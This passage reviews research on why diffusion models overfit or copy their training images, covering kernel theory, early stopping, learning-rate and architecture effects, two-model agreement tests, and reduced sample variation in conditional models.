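Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, reached a similar picture independently. They study the same kind of kernel but with m fixed noise draws per example, so training involves an ordinary nm × nm kernel matrix. Gradient descent fits the matrix's eigenvectors in order of eigenvalue, largest first. When n is much larger than d, two groups of d eigenvalues each matter for the score:

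- Large eigenvalues, of order nm/d, belong to patterns that follow the main directions of the data.
- Small eigenvalues, of order m, belong to patterns made largely of the differences between noise draws for the same example. They exist only if m is above 1.

Directions with small eigenvalues take about n/d times as long to fit as those with large ones. This agrees with the fitting times, which are of order d for the linear part and n for the bumps.

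In the bias-variance analysis, if training runs to the end, the squared bias grows like 1/t² as the noise falls, regardless of the number of examples n. With the best penalty, which stands in for stopping early at the best time, doubling n quarters the squared bias and halves the variance. These scalings come from solving the theory's equations numerically and hold when t is small but well above d/(nm).

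Urfin and colleagues call the small eigenvalues the "memorization" part, but their theory doesn't show that the model copies its training data. When n grows no faster than a power of d, their kernel can only approximate the empirical score. The effect they describe is closer to the overfitting phase of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues.

Their experiments do show copying. They used the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network on 256 to 3,072 small grey CelebA faces, with eight noise draws per face. Keeping only the r largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix imitates early stopping. FID began to improve at about the same r for every number of faces n, but copying started at an r proportional to n. With 3,072 faces, small r gave blurry images and intermediate r gave new faces. With all 24,576 eigenvalues, every sample shown reproduced its training image. The copying test started the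 sampler from noise draws used in training, which makes copying easier than in normal use.

The two groups also appeared in a U-Net trained on 256 faces, and they persisted while the share of copies rose from zero to 86 per cent. Urfin and colleagues then added a penalty on the weights that was just large enough to damp the small eigenvalues. With the penalty, none of the samples were copies for 10,000 steps, compared with about half without it, and the test loss was no worse. This is good evidence that the small eigenvalues drive copying, though 256 images is a very small training set.

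In these experiments, overfitting and copying occur much closer together in training than in the kernel theory, where a very long time separates them. This is probably because the theory assumes data spread over all d dimensions, which keeps the sampler away from the training examples. Faces vary in far fewer dimensions, and Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues exclude such data.

### Image models that overfit without copying

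For practical evidence of this separation, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues cite *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026). Kaiser and Kollmann added noise to training and held-out images, then measured how well EDM models and their successor, EDM2, recovered the clean image in one step. The gap between training and held-out error grew with training time and model size, and was larger for smaller datasets. It peaked at intermediate noise, where the held-out error eventually rose while the training error kept falling.

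They explain the peak with a toy model of points on a circle, in which the diffusion model has learned each training point's position only to within some error. If the noise is much larger than that error, the points blur together. If the noise is much smaller, the diffusion model returns its input almost unchanged. The individual training points affect the result only when the noise and the error are similar in size.

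Kaiser and Kollmann then compared groups of images using the Fréchet distance (the measure behind FID) on features from DINOv2, an image-analysis network. The gap between training and held-out images again grew steadily for one-step reconstructions, but it levelled off or shrank for samples generated from pure noise. It also stayed small when they ran the sampler down to an intermediate noise level and predicted the clean image from there in one step.

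The difference therefore lies in the inputs. Training adds noise to real images, while the sampler's half-finished images differ from those noised images and seem to fall outside the regions where the model has overfitted. This matches the kernel theory, in which the paths avoid the bumps. But a small gap doesn't establish that the samples are good, since their distance from the training images also worsened with long training.

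A later version of the paper, retitled *Beyond Sample Copying*, qualifies the result. On ImageNet, clean images predicted from the sampler's intermediate states were closer to training images than to held-out ones. This bias grew with training time and model size, but the predictions' similarity to held-out images didn't fall. The samples therefore still depend on which images were in the training set, even though they are not copies.

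### Do two models agree?

Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat proposed testing that dependence by training two diffusion models on separate halves of a dataset, then generating an image from each, starting from the same noise. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) analyses this test. With enough CelebA images in each half, the two models produced almost identical, high-quality faces, although they shared no training images. With few images, the models returned different images, each from that model's own training set.

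The test can also track how a model changes during training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and sampled using the same random draws at every step. Once copying began, the two models' samples grew steadily less alike, and each model's samples moved closer to its own training set.

Maillard and Goldt worked out what agreement measures in a linear generator, which multiplies random noise by the square root of the sample covariance. Their data have variance 1 in every direction except one, the main latent factor, where the variance is 1 + β. They track three quantities as n grows:

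- Copying is the similarity between a sample and the closest training example. With one training example, every sample is a multiple of it, so the similarity is 1. For larger n it is about √(2 ln n / n) in very high dimension, or 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.12 for 1,000.
- Agreement is the similarity between the samples of two models started from the same noise. It rises gradually as n becomes comparable to d.
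- Latent recovery is the similarity between the two models' estimates of the strongest direction. It is zero until n/d exceeds 1/β² and then rises.

Their formulas, without regularisation, give the following values.

| β | n/d | Agreement | Latent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, two models produce very similar samples although neither has learned the latent factor that organises the data. Their agreement doesn't reveal this because the latent factor is only one direction out of d. Maillard and Goldt show that agreement bounds the KL divergence per dimension from above and below, while latent recovery determines the largest difference between the true and learned distributions along any single direction.

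In photographs, a few broad features such as overall brightness vary so much that any two models find them early, so the simple measure of latent recovery is high from the start. Maillard and Goldt corrected for this by splitting each image into waves and rescaling every wave to the same strength. The corrected measure has a sharp threshold for linear models on CelebA, for U-Nets they trained, and for the images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. When Maillard and Goldt scrambled the positions of the waves in each image, which preserves the waves' strengths and destroys the relations between them, linear models agreed as much as before, but the corrected measure stayed near zero.

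### What each test detects

Marion and Wu argue that researchers should study what diffusion models learn before the models start to copy their training data, and counting copies isn't enough for that. The table compares the usual tests across four states a model can be in.

| State of the model | Gap between training and test loss | Copies | Agreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises | small | none | high |
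| Stores a small part of its training set | small | all samples | low |
| Overfitted kernel model | large at low noise | none | almost perfect |
| Has learned the empirical score | large at low noise | all samples | low |

The overfitted kernel model passes the agreement test because its smooth part no longer depends on the training set. Two such models started from the same noise would produce the same grey image. Maillard and Goldt point out a similar problem with clustered data, where two models that miss the same cluster can agree closely and still be far from the true distribution. Comparing the samples with held-out images, as FID does, would easily detect the grey image but would be much less sensitive to a missing latent factor that accounts for little of the variation.

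## Why do trained diffusion models mostly escape the harm?

Diffusion models mostly escape the harm mainly because engineers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. In the kernel theory, models copy training images in the last of three training phases. Real networks also start copying late, after a training time that grows in proportion to the number of training images. It also helps that one network handles every noise level, the learning rate is large, and convolutional networks process an image through small windows.

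### Learning takes a fixed time, but copying takes longer with more data

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA faces, in greyscale at 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals they drew 10,000 samples and counted copies with the one-third distance rule of Gu and colleagues. For a network of 4 million parameters, they found two characteristic times:

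- τ_gen, when the FID reaches its lowest level, was about 100,000 steps for every number of faces.
- τ_mem, when copies begin to appear, was about 300 steps per training face.

| Training faces n | τ_gen (steps) | τ_mem, at 300 steps per face |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

By this rule, a network trained on 128 faces starts copying them before it has learned to draw well. The two times are equal at about 330 faces, and with more faces there is a period of training when the samples are both good and new. With 1,024 faces, the samples at 100,000 steps clearly differed from their nearest training images, while those at 1.62 million steps were very close to them.

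The test loss at t = 0.01 began to rise before the copies appeared, so these networks also overfitted for a while without copying. With 32,768 faces, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps.

As networks grew from 1 to 16 million parameters, the time they took to learn and the time they took to start copying both fell in inverse proportion to their width. The window between the two therefore opened at about the same number of training faces regardless of width.

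Bonnaire and colleagues found that the copying time grew in proportion to n even when they trained networks on all n faces at every step, so that each face appeared equally often after the same number of steps, whatever n was. Their runs with 512 faces in each step could not rule out that the delay came from seeing each face less often when there are more of them, because in those runs every face has appeared about 150,000 times by step 300n, whatever n is.

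### Each example pulls with a weight of 1/n

The random-feature network shows where the factor of n comes from. Only its last layer trains, so gradient descent can be solved exactly. The solution depends on a p × p matrix that holds the average products of the features over all noised training examples. Gradient descent fits each eigenvector of this matrix at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. When p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d, Bonnaire and colleagues find these groups:

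- d large eigenvalues, of order p/d, which depend only on the true covariance of the data. Fitting their eigenvectors lowers both the training loss and the test loss.
- n small eigenvalues, of order p/n, which come from the particular training examples. Fitting their eigenvectors lowers the training loss and raises the test loss.
- p − d − n eigenvalues that affect neither loss.

The small eigenvalues shrink as n grows because the loss is an average over the examples. All n examples pull the network towards the d shared directions, but each example's peculiarities pull it with a weight of only 1/n. Overfitting therefore takes about n/d times as long as learning, the same ratio that Urfin and colleagues later found for kernels. With 64 features and 8 examples per dimension, at t = 0.01, the large eigenvalues lie between about 10 and 45, while the formula gives values below 0.4 for the small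 ones.

Bonnaire and colleagues distinguish two kinds of protection. Stopping training early protects even networks able to copy their training data, whereas the protection that George and colleagues found when n exceeds p comes from the network's limited size.

The theory treats each noise level separately and relies partly on the replica method. It explains when the test loss starts to rise but not when copies appear, so the link to copying is supported only by the U-Net experiments. Most of those experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, the usual optimiser for diffusion models, both time scales remained but training needed far fewer steps.

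### Large networks, text and an artificial grammar

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same law independently. They trained much larger networks, with about 500 million parameters, on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. The step at which the training and validation losses diverged grew roughly in proportion to the number of images. By the end of training, the share of samples that were copies ranged from 1 per cent for the largest training set to 100 per cent for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on 16,384 images at the step where the losses diverged, the network had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies. A network with around 30,000 parameters per training image can therefore generalise if training stops early enough.

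The law also held for text. Favero and colleagues trained a 165-million-parameter transformer to fill in masked characters in Wikipedia passages, using between 64 and 1,024 training sequences, and the copying time grew in proportion to the number of sequences.

Stopping training before a diffusion model starts copying its training data doesn't guarantee good samples. Researchers tested this with an artificial grammar, in which each string has eight symbols from an alphabet of 16 and is generated by a tree of rules three levels deep. Only 262,144 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible strings obey the rules, and learning all the rules takes about 4,096 examples. With 256 training strings, the model produced valid strings only once it had begun to copy. With 16,384 training strings, more than 85 per cent of the strings it produced were valid before copying began.

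A deeper grammar, with five levels, needs about 10,000 examples. With 1,024, the model learned the lower levels, but errors at the top two levels fell only once it began copying its training examples. The strings it generated before then were new and locally correct but made no sense as a whole. Early stopping thus prevents copying at any training set size, but the samples are correct only if there is enough data. Learning time grows with the number of examples the rules require, so τ_gen is constant only for a given kind of data.

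Favero and colleagues name the linear law itself as an open problem for deep networks.

### The best moment to stop in a linear model

Farghly and colleagues derive the effect of early stopping exactly for the linear score model, in which the harm came from directions where the training examples don't vary. They assume that the data have variance β in every direction, that d exceeds n, and that the network is very wide and starts from zero. In an unseen direction, the slope of the learned score after training time τ is

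−(1 − e^(−2τσ_t⁴)) / σ_t²

It starts at 0 and ends at −1/σ_t². The correct slope, −1/(α_t²β + σ_t²), lies in between, so training passes through the right answer on its way to the wrong one. The score error per dimension approaches

(1 − n/d) × [(α_t²β + σ_t²)(1 − e^(−2τσ_t⁴))/σ_t² − 1]² / (α_t²β + σ_t²)

plus a remainder of order n/d. The table gives the error in each unseen direction for β = 1 and the schedule in which α_t² + σ_t² = 1.

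| Training time τ | Error at t = 0.1 | Error at t = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | almost 0 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 12 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 700 |
| unlimited | 20 | 2,450 |

At low noise, the best stopping time is about 1/(2σ_t²), while overfitting takes a time of order 1/σ_t⁴ to do its full damage. So there is the most time to stop at the noise levels where overfitting does the most damage. But a network trained on all noise levels at once has a single stopping time, and stopping at τ = 25 is ideal at t = 0.01 but already harmful at t = 0.1.

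The error falls almost to zero only because every direction has the same variance. If the variances differ, each direction passes its correct slope at a different time, and no single stopping time is right for all of them.

### One network for every noise level

To see the effect of sharing one network across noise levels, Farghly and colleagues take the extreme case, in which the linear score model doesn't receive the noise level at all and has to use the same matrix H everywhere. Write ᾱ² and σ̄² for the averages of α_t² and σ_t² over the noise levels, weighted as in the training loss. The best shared matrix is then

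H = −(ᾱ²Σ̂ + σ̄²I)⁻¹

A separate fit at level t would give −(α_t²Σ̂ + σ_t²I)⁻¹. Up to a constant factor, the shared solution is this separate fit with an extra ridge penalty of

(α_t²/ᾱ²) σ̄² − σ_t²

The penalty is positive at every noise level below the average, including the levels where overfitting does the most harm. It comes from the high noise levels, where a steep slope that suits a low noise level would cause large errors.

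With the usual noise-prediction loss, averaged evenly over t from 0 to 1, and β = 1, the weighted average noise variance σ̄² is 0.67. A single matrix therefore has a slope of −1/0.67, or −1.5, in an unseen direction at every noise level. The correct slope is −1, so the error is 0.24. Separate fits have slopes of −5.5 at t = 0.1 and −50 at t = 0.01, which give the errors of 20 and 2,450 in the last row of the table. For other data the correct slope changes with the noise level, and a single matrix has additional error because its slope cannot change.

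To test this on images, Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images without giving them the noise level as an input. They trained each network on noise levels from t = 0.1 to 0.1 + r, with r between 0.0001 and 0.5, and measured all errors at t = 0.1. As the range widened, the training error rose throughout, while the test error first fell and then rose, so sharing across noise levels helps only up to a point.

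The experiment supports the mechanism, but the effect is probably weaker in practice. Ordinary networks take t as an input and can vary their output with it, so the sharing is looser.

### Steps too large for a sharp minimum

A large learning rate can also keep training away from the empirical score. Near a minimum, the loss looks like a bowl, and each step of gradient descent moves the parameters towards the bottom by their distance from it times the learning rate times the curvature. If the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, each step overshoots the bottom and leaves the parameters farther from it than before. Training can therefore settle only in minima flat enough for its learning rate.

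Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Taking a Big Step* for one-dimensional data, a single noise level and a two-layer ReLU network. The proof goes as follows, where η is the learning rate.

1. A minimum in which training can stay has a largest curvature of at most 2/(pη), where p is the number of neurons.
2. When the loss is small, this curvature limits how much the slope of the learned function can vary between the training examples, to roughly 1/(2η).
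3. The slope of the empirical score varies enormously. In the example with training points at −1 and +1 and σ_t² = 0.01, it is about −100 at each point and 9,800 halfway between them.
4. Any network whose loss is close enough to the minimum must also have a slope that varies by an amount of order 1/σ_t².
5. If η is above a threshold proportional to σ_t², these requirements conflict, and training can't settle arbitrarily close to the empirical score.

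The threshold is 4,096σ_t²/(α_t n²Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two examples. For examples drawn uniformly at random from an interval of length 1, n²Δ is of order 1, so the threshold is roughly 4,000σ_t². A learning rate of 1 exceeds the threshold only when σ_t is below about 0.016.

In small experiments, Wu and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 neurons on ten points in the plane. With a learning rate of 0.05, the samples fell close to the training points. With a learning rate of 2, they followed the Gaussian distribution fitted to the training points. This was a good result because the data were Gaussian, but a model of photographs that learned only a Gaussian would be useless. So Wu and colleagues don't claim that larger learning rates improve the samples. The theorem also describes where training can settle, and real training usually stops before it settles.

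### Windows on the image

Each output of a convolutional network depends only on nearby pixels (locality). The network applies the same weights at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output (translation equivariance). In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived the score that minimises the training loss under these constraints.

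With locality alone, the best score at pixel u is

s(x, t)[u] = w_1(u) (α_t x_1[u] − x[u])/σ_t² + … + w_n(u) (α_t x_n[u] − x[u])/σ_t²

This has the form of the empirical score, except that the weight w_i(u) depends on how well the window around u matches the same window in training image i. The empirical score uses one set of weights for the whole image, so every pixel moves towards the same training image, whereas here two distant pixels can move towards different ones. The finished image is a mosaic in which each patch resembles some training patch and neighbouring patches agree where they overlap. If the model is also equivariant, a patch can come from any position in any training image. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches. With equivariance but not locality, the model can produce only shifted copies of training images.

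A convolutional network could escape the harm for a different reason. It could still produce new images at its lowest possible loss, because the best score function it can represent is not the empirical score.

The theory predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli started their formula and a trained network from the same noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. After they fitted the window size at each noise level to the network, the median r² (the share of variation the formula accounts for) was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four image datasets. The formula also reproduces a well-known fault of diffusion models, wrong numbers of limbs, because the windows late in generation are too small to keep distant parts of a body consistent.

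The match is weaker for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. The median r² was about 0.77 for one such network on CIFAR-10. Attention is now common in image models, so locality can't be the whole explanation for them. U-Nets also copy training images when the training set is small and training is long, so Bonnaire and colleagues argue that the main protection must come from something else.

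*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to discrete data and measures the gain from locality by counting configurations. An image of H × W positions with K possible symbols per position has K^(HW) configurations, while a window of w × w positions has only K^(w²). With two symbols, a 16 × 16 image has 2²⁵⁶ configurations and a 3 × 3 window has 512, so even a modest training set covers the windows well. The gain shrinks when the training set is small or the windows are large.

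### What changes when the training recipe changes

Marion and Wu trained their five sizes of U-Net on CIFAR-10 as part of a larger study, in which they also varied the number of images from 2,048 to 16,384, the batch size from 16 to 128 and the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004. They considered overfitting to begin when the test loss diverges from the training loss, and they judged image quality by the smallest distance between generated and real images before that point.

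| Change | Onset of overfitting | Best image quality before onset |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | later, in proportion | better |
| Larger network | sooner | better |
| Larger batches | sooner, in proportion | worse |
| Larger learning rate | sped up by less than the increase | better |

More images and larger networks both improve quality, but they move the onset of harm in opposite directions, so the ratio of model size to data size can't describe the outcome by itself. The benefits of small batches and large learning rates are consistent with the idea that training settles only in flat minima. But these benefits appear midway through training, where the theorem of Wu and colleagues doesn't apply.

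The batch-size result is hard to reconcile with the full-dataset experiment of Bonnaire and colleagues. If copying starts after a number of steps proportional to n and inversely proportional to the batch size, that number should not depend on n when every step uses all n images. Yet the copying time in the experiment still grew with n. Increasing the batch size may speed up training only while batches are small, but neither paper tests this.

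Marion and Wu hadn't predicted the double descent in image quality over training time. In a typical run with 2,048 images, the FID fell, rose and fell again, whether they compared the samples with training images or held-out ones, so ordinary overfitting can't be the cause. They checked whether the network learned different noise levels at different times and found no pattern that would explain the double descent. The FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues for 1,024 faces have the same double dip, but similar experiments on ImageNet didn't show it.

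FID did not detect copying. Training and held-out images come from the same distribution and are similar as sets, so the samples are nearly the same distance from both. In the experiments, the two distances stayed almost equal even as the samples changed from new images to copies. Choosing the checkpoint with the best FID therefore doesn't guarantee a model that doesn't copy.

### Is the question of copying settled?

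Marion and Wu argue that researchers have largely answered why large diffusion models don't copy their training data. The training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so for large datasets it exceeds any reasonable training budget. They therefore want the field to study what models learn before then.

Their argument is well supported for wholesale copying. Several groups independently found the linear law in networks with under a million to 500 million parameters, on images and on text. Marion and Wu struggled to find any set-up that produced both good images and eventual copying within a practical amount of training.

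The case is weaker as an explanation because nobody has derived the law for deep networks, and applying it to models with billions of parameters trained on billions of images is an extrapolation. Marion and Wu say that the interactions between capacity, optimisation and architecture remain poorly understood. For networks too small to store the whole training set, *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* offers a rule that doesn't involve training time. The rule compares the training loss of a model that stores part of the data with that of a model that generalises. The network size at which the two losses cross predicted when trained networks began to copy.

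Others dispute how much the law covers. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) calls it unresolved whether diffusion models "truly generalise at all". The disagreement is partly over what "generalise" means, since not copying the training data is only one part of generalising, and Marion and Wu also regard the other part as open.

The more serious difficulty is that a single copying time describes a whole model, while privacy and copyright concern individual images. Bonnaire and colleagues acknowledge that some industrial models copy part of their training data even though the dataset is large. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, predict which part. In their theory, a model copies a training image if the expected number of other training images within a certain distance of it is below one, and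 blends neighbours if the number is above one. U-Nets trained on CIFAR-10 behaved as predicted. The same network produced both copies and new images, and as the training set grew, copying stopped first in crowded regions and last around isolated images. An unusual photograph may therefore still be copied when the dataset is large enough to protect typical ones. Merger and Goldt also cite work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, which found that models whose training had stopped early produced both copies and new samples.

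*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports nearly the opposite order. It records the training step at which each example first appears among the samples, and the most probable examples appeared first. Repetition can't explain this, because every example in the training set was unique. Parts of examples also appeared before whole ones, so the models stored common features first. This study tracks when an example first appears, while the other measures how strongly samples collapse onto it. But their results conflict on which images need protection, and the linear law doesn't resolve the conflict.

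## What happens when generation is conditioned on an input, such as a low-resolution image?

Many diffusion models receive an input along with the noise, such as a caption or a blurred photograph, and generate an image that fits this input, called the condition. A conditional model has to learn the average of the images that fit a condition, which is ordinary regression, and also how those images vary around the average, which ordinary regression does not model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, worked out what a very wide network learns of each. The network predicts the average as accurately as ridge regression does, but the variation it learns shrinks to nothing. They call this combination malign generalisation.

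### One training image per condition

Here x is the image and y is the condition, so regression now predicts x from y. In Kim and Lee's setting, each training image x_i has its own distinct condition y_i. This is true of low-resolution photographs and nearly true of captions, but not of class labels, which many images share. Training adds noise to the image and leaves the condition clean.

Only x_i is paired with y_i, so the exact fit at y_i points straight at x_i, as it did when Gu and colleagues gave every image its own meaningless label. Unlike those labels, y_i carries information, and users will supply new conditions. The training loss doesn't constrain the model at new conditions, just as a regression loss doesn't constrain a model at new inputs, so many exact fits are again possible, and some may predict well.

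### Splitting the test error

A prediction of the noise implies a guess x̂ at the clean image, and the error in the noise is α_t/σ_t times the error in the guess. For a fixed condition, the guess varies with x_t, so it has an average and a spread of its own. Kim and Lee split the test error accordingly:

noise-prediction error = (α_t²/σ_t²) × (conditional-mean error + residual error)

The conditional-mean error is the squared distance between the model's average prediction for a condition and the true average image. The residual error compares a particular prediction's deviation from the model's average with the actual image's deviation from the true average. The cross term vanishes because both deviations average to zero for a given condition. Kim and Lee also track the prediction variance, or how much the predictions vary within a condition.

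They compute all three for a random-feature network on Gaussian data in which every coordinate of x has variance 1. λ is the variance of x that remains in a direction once the condition y is known. In their model of denoising, y is a noisy copy of x, and λ is the same in every direction. In their model of super-resolution, y determines x exactly in some directions (λ = 0) and gives no information about it in the others (λ = 1).

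When the condition is informative and the noise is low, the test error peaks near p = n and falls again as the network widens, which looks like benign overfitting. In the unconditional model, unlimited noise draws remove this peak. The second fall comes from the conditional-mean part of the error. The residual part rises or levels off, and the prediction variance drops below that of the true denoiser.

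The table applies their formulas to the denoising case at t = 0.01, with 32 examples per dimension and a condition that explains 16/17 of the variance, so λ is 0.059.

| Quantity, per dimension | True denoiser | Infinitely wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional-mean error | 0 | 0.002 |
| Residual error | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| Prediction variance | 0.044 | 0 |
| Noise-prediction error | 0.74 | 3.0 |

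The wide network predicts the average almost exactly, but its noise prediction is three times worse than always guessing zero. The harm depends on the noise level, and at t = 0.1 the same calculation gives an error of 0.27, compared with a best possible error of 0.21.

### Why the variation disappears

Every noised copy of x_i has the same condition and the same correct answer, x_i, so to fit them all, the network has to give the same guess whatever noise x_t contains. Kim and Lee show that, apart from a small penalty term, the training loss equals α_t times the average slope of the guess with respect to x_t, measured at the noised training examples.

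A flexible network could have zero slope near the training examples and the correct slope elsewhere. The linear part of a random-feature network has the same slope everywhere, so fitting the training set flattens its response at new conditions too. In the example above, the correct slope is 0.75 and the infinitely wide network's slope is 0.

The rest is a function of y alone. Kim and Lee prove that it is as accurate as ridge regression of x on y with a penalty that comes from the curvature of the activation, which is a case of self-induced regularisation. The difference between x_i and the average image for y_i acts as label noise. The network reproduces this difference at the training condition y_i, so it outputs a copy of x_i, but the difference has almost no effect at new conditions.

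Overfitting is still benign for the average, but not for the variation, because the wide network hides the variation as if it were label noise and a generator has to reproduce it. If the guess ignores x_t at every noise level, the score always points at one image, and the sampler ends there regardless of its random draws. The overfitted kernel model produced a single grey image, while this model produces a single image per condition.

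Kim and Lee checked this by running the full sampler with random-feature networks on 2,048 examples of 64-dimensional data. As the networks got wider, the samples for a new condition became less varied than the true distribution, and their average became more accurate beyond p = n. No sample copied a training example.

### Why an informative condition brings copying sooner

Copying happens at the training conditions, so Kim and Lee measure it by the training loss. When n and p are both much larger than d, the loss is close to the average over directions of

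α_t²φλ / (α_t²φλ + σ_t²)

where φ is the share of the training examples that the network has not yet fitted. It falls as p/n grows and doesn't depend on the condition. A better condition lowers λ, and only the product φλ matters, so the network can reach the same loss while fitting fewer examples.

For a training error of 0.33 at t = 0.01, φ has to fall to 0.01 in a direction the condition gives no information about, which takes roughly 4.5 features per training example with the tanh activation. If the condition explains 16/17 of the variance, φ has to fall only to 0.17, which takes about one feature per example.

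Part of this effect depends on how one defines a copy. In the super-resolution model, the ratio of the training loss to the true score's training loss is the same however many directions the condition reveals. Revealing more directions doesn't make the network fit the rest of the image any sooner, but it brings the output closer to the whole training image because the condition supplies more of it. Kim and Lee argue that copying should be judged on the whole image, the standard also used in the extraction studies. In the denoising model, however, a better condition lowers the loss ratio too.

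### Faces from 64, 16 or 4 pixels

Kim and Lee then trained U-Nets on 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 × 32 pixels for 200,000 steps. In super-resolution, the condition was the face averaged down to 8 × 8, 4 × 4 or 2 × 2 pixels. In denoising, it was the face, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, plus fixed noise. They generated 4,096 images using conditions from the training set and counted copies with the one-third rule. The table gives the results for networks with a base width of 32 channels.

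| Condition | Samples that copy a training image |
|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels | 91% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 19% |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 0% |
| Noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 97% |
| Noise of standard deviation 0.4 | 45% |
| Noise of standard deviation 2 | 3% |

With the 8 × 8 condition, the share of copies was 12 per cent at 16 channels and 99 per cent at 64. The condition was equally informative at every width, so it can't explain most of the copies alone. With a quarter of the faces, copying began in narrower networks, and even with the 2 × 2 condition the share was 75 per cent at 64 channels and 100 per cent at 128.

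In nearly every setting, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the samples for new conditions were copies, but when the conditions were informative, the samples were nearly identical to one another. In the runs on 8,192 faces, widening the network from 16 to 128 channels reduced the variance among samples for the same condition by a factor of 10 to 100 in most settings, but by a factor of about three with the 2 × 2 condition.

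The evidence on the average is weaker because nobody knows the true average face for a given set of pixels. Kim and Lee instead measured the error between the mean of 64 samples and the original photograph. For the conditions that led to copying, this error peaked mildly near the width where copying began, then fell.

All the networks trained for the same number of steps, but Bonnaire and colleagues had found that wider networks start copying sooner. The width sweep therefore doesn't separate the effect of width from the effect of being further along in training. Stopping the wide networks earlier might have preserved the variation.

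The Gaussian model leaves out much of what matters in practice:

- The average image is a linear function of the condition, which suits ridge regression. The average of photographs need not be.
- The network has a frozen first layer, handles each noise level separately and trains to the minimum of a lightly penalised loss, so the theory covers neither feature learning nor early stopping.
- Both the theory and the U-Nets feed the condition in alongside the noisy image. Text-to-image models usually inject it through attention or normalisation layers.
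- Each condition belongs to one image, whereas large collections contain duplicated images and reused captions.

The derivation also isn't fully rigorous because it replaces the nonlinear features with Gaussian equivalents, but simulations in 256 dimensions typically came within 3 per cent of the formulas.

### Copying in other conditional models

Work on 3D shapes supports the claim that finer conditions lead to more copying. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 323-million-parameter model on 50,000 captioned 3D objects and tested whether generated shapes lay closer to the training set than held-out shapes did. Copying increased as captions went from a phrase to a sentence to a paragraph, and as class labels went from six broad categories to sixteen specific ones. They think this happens because fewer training examples match a finer condition,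 so the model can more easily tie the condition to a particular example.

Kaiser and Kollmann reasoned the same way about class labels. Their toy model of points on a circle predicts that using more classes widens the gap between training and held-out error. For Stable Diffusion, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) cites work by Somepalli and colleagues that identified specific captions as a major cause of copying.

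How much a model copies depends on the sampler's settings as well as on training. One such setting is the strength of guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the condition. Pu and colleagues found that copying was strongest at a moderate setting of 3 and weaker at higher ones, perhaps because strong guidance makes the model concentrate on part of the caption. For instance, a lamp described by its shade and base came out as a near-copy at 3 and as little more than a cylinder at 5.

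### Lost variation in other conditional models

Many conditional models lose variation, but few experiments tie this loss to overfitting. The closest test is in *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Flow models are closely related to diffusion models but learn a velocity instead of a score. The experiments covered predicted rewards for simulated robots, the response of cells to genetic changes and drugs, and a robot pushing a block.

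Early in training, the samples varied too much because a model that hasn't yet learned to separate nearby conditions blends their distributions. For an idealised smooth model, Sharma and colleagues prove that the excess variance is, on average, at least the squared error of the predicted mean. Until the training and validation losses diverged, ranges meant to contain a given share of held-out answers contained about that share or more. After that, they contained too few held-out answers but still contained the training ones. This agrees with Kim and Lee about overfitted models, and it suggests that models stopped before they overfit can produce samples that vary too much.

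Weather and climate models offer a practical check because forecasters routinely compare the spread of a forecast ensemble with its error. In *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026), diffusion models that add fine detail to coarse climate fields had a low average error, but the spread of their samples systematically underestimated the true error. The diffusion ensemble in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) also varied too little. A model trained without diffusion, on a score that rewards the right spread, came much closer to that spread, but the diffusion model produced sharper storms.

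These results fit a good average with too little variation, but neither comparison varies the size of the diffusion model or its training time. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) compares two sizes of a climate emulator. The version with more parameters had 12 to 31 per cent too little spread over the first five days. Its developers suspect overfitting but didn't test whether stopping training earlier would help. Conditioning on unfamiliar kinds of input can also produce too little variation. In *Multi-model ocean oxygen fields predicted by conditional diffusion models* (2026), for climate models absent from training, intervals meant to contain the true value 96 per cent of the time contained it 21 per cent of the time. Widening the spread by a factor fitted on other climate models raised this to 87 per cent.

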